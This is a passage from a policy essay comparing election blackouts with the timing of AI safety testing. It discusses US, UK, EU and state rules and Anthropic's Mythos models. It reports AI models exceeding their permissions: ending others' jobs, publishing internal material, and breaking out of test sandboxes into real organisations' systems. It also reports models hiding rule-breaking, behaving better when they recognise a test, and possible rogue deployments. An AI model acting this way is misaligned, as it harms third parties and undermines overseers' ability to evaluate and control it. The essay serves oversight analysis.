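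The committee also wanted the Australian Electoral Commission to enforce the legal grounds for voting early, such as travel or illness. This would probably do more for coverage than removing a quiet first week, since it could move voters back to election day. But staff would have to question voters at the door, and they would turn away some who had good reasons but could not easily prove them. The Poll Bludger pointed out that the commission had encouraged early voting by opening more centres (511 in 2019, up from 436), and said it was too late to reverse the habit. Parliament seems to have taken a similar view, since in 2025 it gave more people the right to vote early.

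## Which AI safeguards are tied to the moment of release?

Many government checks on AI models are timed by the release date, which the developer chooses and can change, whereas election law usually fixes polling day well in advance. American and British government testers examine some new models before release, if the developer agrees. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to test their models, or report on them, by the time the models reach the market.

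| Safeguard | Trigger | Length | Who tests | Power to stop a release | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Planned release to "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days | US agencies | None | At release to those partners |
| US testing centre | Agreement with a developer | No fixed length | The centre's staff | None | Depends on the agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer grants access | No fixed length | The institute's staff | None | When access ends |
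| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | No fixed length | The developer | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Main duties continue after release |
| California's SB 53 | First outside use of a new or substantially modified model | No fixed length | The developer | None | When the developer publishes its report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | No fixed length | The developer | None | When the developer publishes its report |

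### Thirty days before the first partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a secret benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for that decision while they are still building the model.

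The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these outside organisations together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. A hospital network, for example, could use the model to find security flaws in its own systems before criminals get access to the model.

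The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. It gives the government no further period of access between those two dates. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, nonetheless describes the government's access as a review before public release.

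Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model five days before sending it to partners still complies with the order, although the detailed framework that agencies later wrote may call for more. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. According to the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The final order had the shorter period, which another law firm, A&O Shearman, considers the most significant change from the draft.

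If the agencies find something alarming on day 20, the order gives them no power to delay the release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, point out that the order also sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. They think those companies may still be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

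The government has put pressure on developers in other ways. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and lists this separately from the voluntary review. A developer that knows about this case has good reason to listen when an agency objects, even though the order itself makes the objection purely advisory.

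The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in coverage because major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The definition is narrow in at least one respect, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

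### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

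Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that White House officials and agencies now decide whose models may go on sale and who may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. A coalition of groups from the left and the right also called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to bigger companies.

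The government quickly sent a first response of 132 pages. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, described the framework as "very partly" revealed (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

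Its letter of 30 October came with an index describing each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the contents:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework;
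- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argues that disclosing some of this could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the list of partners comes from the companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November.

The earliest of the 28 messages in the index dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework document, so the government seems to have begun clearing partners before it finished writing the rules. The messages also support half of Protect Democracy's complaint, since they show that officials have a say in which customers get a covered model first. But nothing in the index shows that officials decide which companies may release a model at all, and the order itself denies them that power.

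There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them to avoid the designation, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American agencies fear most. An attacker would seem to gain much less from knowing how many days the agencies get or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centres, which already have security clearance and don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. An outside assessor would add time and expense, which the Federation considers manageable,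 but any extra days would have to fit within the 30-day window.

The secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the framework's coverage, which is the share of models crossing the threshold that the agencies tested before anyone outside the company used them.

### A testing centre with three names

The order added to an arrangement that began under President Biden, when the Commerce Department set up a small US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST (2025)). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

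The centre's latest change of name made little difference to its official job. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing, in almost the same words that NIST used in 2025 but with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a wider range of dangers than the order's benchmark covers.

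Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also covered a longer period. According to the Congressional Research Service, they gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. But they did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every leading company. Taft lists Google, xAI and Microsoft as other companies that had submitted models to the centre before the order.

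A foreign company without an agreement can release its model before the centre has seen it. The centre recently assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 with weights that anyone can download.

The centre also has a part in the new framework. Assessments under the order may build on its existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It has few resources for the work, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. In April the department removed the researcher Collin Burns four days after he took over the post, which Representative Ro Khanna complained about in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). Burns's successor resigned within months.

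Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, and that an official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen. More money would help with the time limit, since a larger staff can run more tests at once, but it wouldn't help the public tell whether anyone had softened the results.

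### Which government tests first

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests leading models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, though Levi and colleagues consider the government's testing role more firmly established in Britain than in the American framework. The institute can report a dangerous result to the developer but can't forbid the release.

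In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cited Politico. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A simpler explanation for putting the American review first was "because they're American companies," according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

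Anthropic then limited the institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The White House request may therefore not fully explain the company's decisions.

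The administration reversed its request within weeks. By 11 October, developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the Telegraph.

The order of testing matters because both governments work towards the same release date. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned release, and American agencies use their full 30 days. If the British have to wait, they get only five days unless the developer postpones the release. If both governments test at the same time, each can have about a month, although a secret is more likely to leak because more people have access to an unreleased model.

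### Release in three laws

The central event in the EU's AI Act is "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the European Union for the first time. By then, the developer of any general-purpose model must have technical documentation that covers its training, testing and evaluation. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act says pose systemic risk, must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The Act's preamble says they should do this in particular before first placing the model on the market.

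One of the Act's deadlines can fall months before a model's release. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will, and it may learn this before training begins.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, however. The Act's voluntary code of practice asks developers for a detailed safety report by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases allows another 15 working days. Officials may therefore start reading the report after people have started using the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models with fines. It can also run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Many of the developer's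 duties continue after release.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far it involved outside evaluators. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to block the release of a model whose report shows serious risks.

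California law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore send a model to METR for testing without publishing anything. If it gives the same model to a bank for everyday work, the report is due, even if the public won't get access for another two months. In a staged release, the report is therefore due at the first stage.

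The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on developers to publish what they have found.

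None of the three laws sets a minimum number of days for testing. A company could test a model for three months or for a week and still meet California's deadline, as long as it published an accurate report on time.

### The case for checking at release

A company about to launch a model has good reasons to cooperate with testers. It may want government customers, and a dangerous flaw discovered after launch would be expensive and embarrassing. It can also still act on what testers find, by training the model further or strengthening its refusals, before customers have built products on it.

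Checking a model before release also protects people who have no say in the matter. Someone can attack a hospital with a model the hospital never bought. The Congressional Research Service thinks the order's review could help agencies find vulnerabilities and ways to abuse models earlier. If trusted partners then repair their systems before the general release, defenders get a head start that a later check couldn't give them.

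Checks before release matter most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw it or block a user. Protect Democracy describes the White House framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If that is accurate, the framework leaves out many of the models that most need a check before release.

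A release date is also relatively easy to identify, like the start of an electoral blackout. Officials and journalists can see when a company launches a product and ask whether it published its report. Nobody has to decide whether an ordinary week of software development has made the model dangerous.

The same date gives the developer a reason to hurry. Each week of delay means lost sales and may let a competitor launch first, and the company usually has marketing plans and waiting customers. Levi and colleagues advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their schedules and to warn customers of possible delays. A company that follows this advice has much more room to postpone after a bad result than one that hands over the model a week before an announced launch. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that is short of time can launch despite the bad result.

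### How long testers have had

According to GPT-4's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, the original training ended in August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which left about seven months for testing and further safety training. The schedule was much tighter by April 2025. METR had about three weeks with an earlier version of OpenAI's o3 before the model's release.

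The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A 30-day review would have missed them, while the 90 days in the draft order might have been enough.

These examples all come from one company, and they don't measure quite the same thing. The seven months were the whole period between training and release, when OpenAI was also changing the model, whereas the three weeks were the time one outside group had for testing. Testers have also gained experience and better tools since GPT-4, so they may now find in a week what once took a month. But newer models can do far more, so there is more to check.

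The order's 30 days are fairly generous compared with METR's three weeks, provided that agencies get all 30 with the version the company will release. If the developer sends an improved version on day 25, the agencies have five days left to check whether their earlier results still hold.

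## Which AI decisions fall outside the testing window?

A developer that sends testers an improved model on day 25 of a 30-day review is at least giving them the version it plans to release. But its own staff may have worked with earlier versions for weeks, and customers may later use versions that no outsider has examined. The most complete record is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, because the company published several of the dates and many of its own mistakes.

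### Use inside the company

In January 2025, METR listed three dangers that arise before a model is released: someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research while staff rely on it. A test just before release does little about any of these, so METR asked companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

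In February 2026, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general internal use for 24 hours of safety checks because the model had shown such large gains during training. The company had never done this before. Previously, staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen checks that ran in parallel. For example, the team replayed a week of real staff requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

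The check missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only after people began using the model for real work. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to end one job on a shared server, it also ended everyone else's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another time, it published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. The company admits it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it.

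Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated tests do not easily reproduce a work session that runs for many hours on networked computers. Because only a small group had access, the model was not used for the variety of tasks it would later be given. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Some of the behaviour was also very rare. If it appears in a fraction *p* of interactions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* interactions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 95 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Anthropic found that early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At exactly that rate, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary interactions to be fairly sure of seeing it once. The whole assessment of the model's behaviour ran throughout the later stages of training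 and produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Those tests targeted bad behaviour, so they probably provoked it more often than ordinary work does, but a single day was still very little time to find it.

By then the staff were using the model extensively in their work. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic also gave the model wider permissions and less supervision than earlier models because it was usually more reliable.

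This early use had some merit, because Anthropic was monitoring it and found problems that its tests had not produced. A longer ban on internal use would have delayed the harm, but also their discovery. Anthropic considers the risks manageable in hindsight and plans to repeat the 24-hour check with better preparation.

Other companies face similar risks. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part voluntarily and could redact details. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people knowing. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it removed some material supporting its main claims, so readers can't check all the evidence.

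### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper looked at how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat models that stay inside a company. They found three gaps by reading the wording of the rules, not by studying cases of companies exploiting those gaps.

It is sometimes unclear whether the rules apply to a model used inside the company that develops it. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or "into service", which the Act defines to include a company's "own use". A model that writes its developer's software is arguably in service and under development at once. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, so a company could let 50 engineers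 use a model for six weeks and argue that this was not extensive.

Assessing a changing model at fixed times leaves another gap. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change looked important enough to report. California and New York require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, which limits how long such a change can go unreported, but a model can still change a lot in three months.

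The last gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. Customers, journalists and competitors may notice a fault in a public product, but they don't see models used only inside the company. The EU code's detailed safety report covers only models that go on the market, so for internal models, officials mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. The quarterly summaries in California and New York don't include the underlying test results either.

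Closing these gaps would have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have real trade secrets, and that broader rules could burden ordinary research. But they point out that regulators in other dangerous industries inspect confidential work without publishing it.

### Harm during the tests

Testing can itself do harm. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Anthropic's models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

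The earliest of these three cases dated from April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

All four cases happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The models ran without some of the safeguards that customers get, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying model could do. The harm therefore happened during the testing window and affected organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

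Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models' behaviour. But after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet.

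Anthropic acknowledged that it had not foreseen misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. When it released its next models, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

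Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation isn't always possible, because some tests need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A longer testing window would also give a model without its usual safeguards more time to take such actions.

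It is disputed whether the AI Act covers such tests. A developer can point to the exemption for research and testing, but the same article excludes testing "in real world conditions" from that exemption. The developer could answer that it had planned a simulation and that an accident doesn't turn a simulation into a real-world test. That is a plausible reading of the text, but it would give an outside organisation less protection against a badly run test than against a product on sale.

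The exemption may also matter less for developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code. Kwon and Casper note that signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Whether an intrusion is serious enough to report would then not depend on whether the testing was research.

### Selected users before the public

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using the model. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic did not offer it to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A safeguard triggered by public release would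 never have applied to this model, though partners used it for months. California's law would treat the partners' access as deployment.

Anthropic also protected the partners' version differently. Its software monitored requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, since defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Anthropic relied mostly on choosing trustworthy partners and restricting them to defensive work.

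On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, passes requests on some dangerous subjects to a less capable model, which happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5, for selected users, lifts some of those restrictions. Tests of Fable 5's safeguards therefore show little about what a Mythos 5 user could do, so each version needs its own tests.

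Access can also widen without a new model. Anthropic planned from the start to extend Mythos 5 beyond its first users through a broader programme. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026) announced access to a later version for security teams in American public bodies. Each new group makes its own decisions to use the model, often after the tests for the original release have finished.

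Giving a powerful model to 150 vetted organisations is still much safer than giving it to everyone at once. It also lets the developer learn from real use before a wider release. Anthropic said it would use its findings on Mythos Preview to design safeguards for later models.

### Changes after release

OpenAI had been offering GPT-4o for almost a year when it updated the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. Tests from the model's launch in May 2024 could not have found this fault, because the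 update introduced it.

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if users give it better tools or more computing time. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still improving at that limit. The result is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and a user who paid for 500 million tokens might get further than any tester has.

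Kwon and Casper note that the EU's code lists extra tools and computing as reasons for a developer to update its report on a model. But the developer decides whether the change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety case.

The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one people use. The system card for Mythos Preview describes outside hacking tests of an "early snapshot", which completed a simulated attack on a company network but failed one on industrial equipment. AISI's first results show the same pattern. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the network attack could easily be chance, but the model had never completed the industrial attack before.

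The research group Epoch AI also says that the version of Mythos Preview the Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger than an early internal version. If AISI's second test used that stronger version, the partners had been using it for about five weeks when AISI published the results on 13 May. The outside testers' hacking results in the system card would then have understated what the partners could do with the model on their first day.

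Developers lose most of their control over later changes when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model on their own computers. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned a Meta model using one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests. A test of the original model's refusals, though accurate on release day, would not have predicted how the modified copy behaved. The developer may never learn that such a copy exists, and so would not know to test it.

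### The dates for one model

Mythos Preview's published dates make it possible to set real use beside outside testing, although one important set of dates is missing.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use the model | Outside testing | Days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 24 February | A small group of testers at Anthropic | Unknown | None outside the 24-hour check |
| 24 February to 7 April | Anthropic's staff and some outside pilot users | METR, Epoch AI and others tested it before 7 April, on unpublished dates | 42 |
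| 7 April to 9 June | Staff and about 150 partner organisations | AISI published results for a newer version on 13 May | 63 |
| From 9 June | Selected users began moving to Mythos 5 | Testers had moved to newer models | Unknown |

Staff used the model for 42 days before the partner release. Nobody has published how many of those days came before outside testing began. If outsiders started on 24 February, none did. If they had only the last three weeks, as METR did with OpenAI's o3, the first 21 days came before testing. Another 63 days followed the partner release, though outside testing had not completely stopped, since AISI examined the newer version at some point.

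On these dates, 40 per cent of the 105 days of use came before the partner release. This figure can't replace the share of votes in the coverage formula, because days of use, unlike votes, are not equal. One day with 150 organisations probably involves far more decisions than one with a few pilot users, and a single internal decision about training the next model could matter more than thousands of customers' requests. Anthropic has not published the usage figures needed to weight the days. It is also unclear when the outside pilot users got access, so some people outside the company may have used the model before any independent tester had finished.

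### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the problem that models can often tell a test from real use. Anthropic looked for this problem in Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activity as well as its written answers. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. It thought this was low enough for its overall assessment to remain useful.

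Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of real sessions, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The rate of misbehaviour that testers see will then be close to

(1 − *r*) × *q*

If the true rate is ten in 10,000 and the model recognises 29 per cent of tests, testers will see about seven in 10,000. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will see one in 20,000. A longer testing window allows more tests and reduces random error, but the measured rate will still be too low. If the window is too short, even realistic tests may be too few, or come too late for the people already using the model.

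The 29 per cent figure can't simply be plugged into this formula. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, and then its suspicion doesn't bias the result. But the most extreme scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, and those are the ones where testers most need an accurate result. The bias could therefore be smaller or larger than the formula suggests.

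Reading a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that those models also showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it. One remedy, which Anthropic used during the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, is to suppress the internal activity associated with that awareness and rerun the tests. This can improve a test without lengthening it.

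Models can also mistake the real internet for part of a simulation, as some did in the hacking incidents. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Such a test could exaggerate the danger if the same models would stop on the real internet. But when Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm and still carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its statements that it was in a simulation did not reliably predict what it would do outside one.

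## Does the comparison between elections and AI hold?

A model that recognises a test has no counterpart among voters, but the other AI problems look much like those of an electoral blackout. The resemblance depends on an argument with five steps:

1. Somebody ties a safeguard to a date or an event.
2. At that time, people make most of the protected decisions while the safeguard applies.
3. Those decisions later spread over a longer period.
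4. The rule stays the same.
5. The safeguard therefore protects a smaller share of the decisions than it used to.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument when applied to AI. If it is false, people may still lack protection, but no protection has eroded because they never had any.

### Checking the steps

In Australia all five steps hold reasonably well. When Parliament introduced the blackout in 1983, people needed a reason to vote early in person, so most presumably voted on the day. By 2025 more than half voted early. The blackout's coverage, excluding postal votes, fell from about 60 per cent to 56 per cent in three years, although the rule did not change. It is less certain how much voters lost, since late advertising seems to persuade few people in a general election.

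The argument does not apply everywhere. Ireland's blackout never reached step 3, because nearly everyone still voted on polling day. India avoids the problem at step 1, because each area's silence period is timed to its own polling day.

Step 1 is true of most government testing of AI, which happens shortly before release. Step 3 is partly true, because staff and selected partners use models before the public does, and developers keep changing the models after release. Step 2 is much harder to establish. Kwon and Casper trace the current rules to older product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before deploying it and that the danger comes from outside users. That may never have been true of AI. Before 2026, Anthropic's staff could already use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready.

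Voting spread over a longer period because legislatures allowed it, and they could have foreseen the effect on blackouts. A company needs no permission to use its own model, so the window may never have covered internal use. The danger to the public is the same either way, but the safeguard has eroded only if its window once covered that use.

The stakes of internal use have clearly grown, whether or not its timing has changed. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90 per cent of internal code. A fault in a model that staff use for six weeks before release can do far more harm if the model writes most of the company's software than if it drafts a few emails.

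Step 4 also fits AI poorly. Australia has kept its blackout for four decades, while the European Union, California and New York have written rules for advanced models in the past few years. Some of those rules cover internal use.

Checking step 5 requires coverage figures from two dates, which nobody outside the companies has. Electoral commissions publish daily counts of early votes, but there seems to be no comparable public record of AI use. The evidence therefore shows a gap in AI testing, but not that the gap has widened.

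### Counting AI decisions

An election blackout helps only people who decide while it lasts, but an AI test can inform decisions months later, as long as the model and its uses stay close to what was tested. For AI, coverage therefore has to mean the share of use that falls between a relevant test and the first change that makes its results out of date.

Suppose staff send a model 10,000 requests a day for 42 days before testing ends, and the public then sends it 10 million a day for 100 days. The early use amounts to 420,000 requests out of about a billion, or 0.04 per cent. If the developer makes an important change halfway through the 100 days and doesn't test again, the share of requests handled by a tested version falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent. By this count, untested updates reduce coverage far more than internal use does.

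The share that a safeguard covers can mislead, however, when somebody can choose where to act. If a blackout covers 60 per cent of voters, about that many get whatever benefit it offers. But a criminal can look for a way to reach an AI model that the developer hasn't tested, so testing the safeguards on 60 per cent of the routes may prevent very little.

Results can also stop being relevant even when the model stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build AI agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. A customer who connects an agent to a payroll system may be the first person to see how it behaves there.

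### Undoing a decision

Most voters can't take back a ballot, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw the model or an update to it. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing a ChatGPT update three days after it made the model too flattering. Withdrawal doesn't undo what has already happened, but it limits the damage. A missed check therefore does less harm with a hosted model than with a vote if the harm builds up slowly and somebody notices it.

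Nobody can recall published model weights, and people can go on using and modifying a downloaded model for years, whereas an early ballot affects one election. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, also notes that developers can't observe incidents once the weights are out.

### Who controls the timetable

Millions of Australians choose separately when to vote, and it is hard to imagine any of them voting early to escape the blackout. The blackout covers fewer votes as a side effect of people voting when it is convenient. Parties, however, plan around the rule by moving their advertising. An AI developer can both change the timing, as voters do, and plan around the rule, as parties do, because it decides when people start using its model and knows which event triggers the test.

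Under the American Executive Order 14409, the timing of government access can depend on the developer's plans. The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release" it to trusted partners. Suppose a company plans a release for 1 June and gives agencies the model on 2 May. It then postpones the release to 1 July and keeps training the model throughout June. The order doesn't entitle the agencies to a second period of access, although the unpublished framework might.

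No one has shown that developers time their releases to avoid testing. Concentrated control also helps regulators. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. An agency with the right powers could ask each of them when staff began using a model, whereas an electoral commission could not expect reliable answers if it asked two million postal voters when they marked their ballots.

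### A ban and a test

A blackout restricts what people may say to voters, so lengthening it suppresses more speech. The free-speech objection that American and Canadian judges raised against election rules has little bearing on AI testing, which doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A longer test does take more of the developer's time and may delay useful products.

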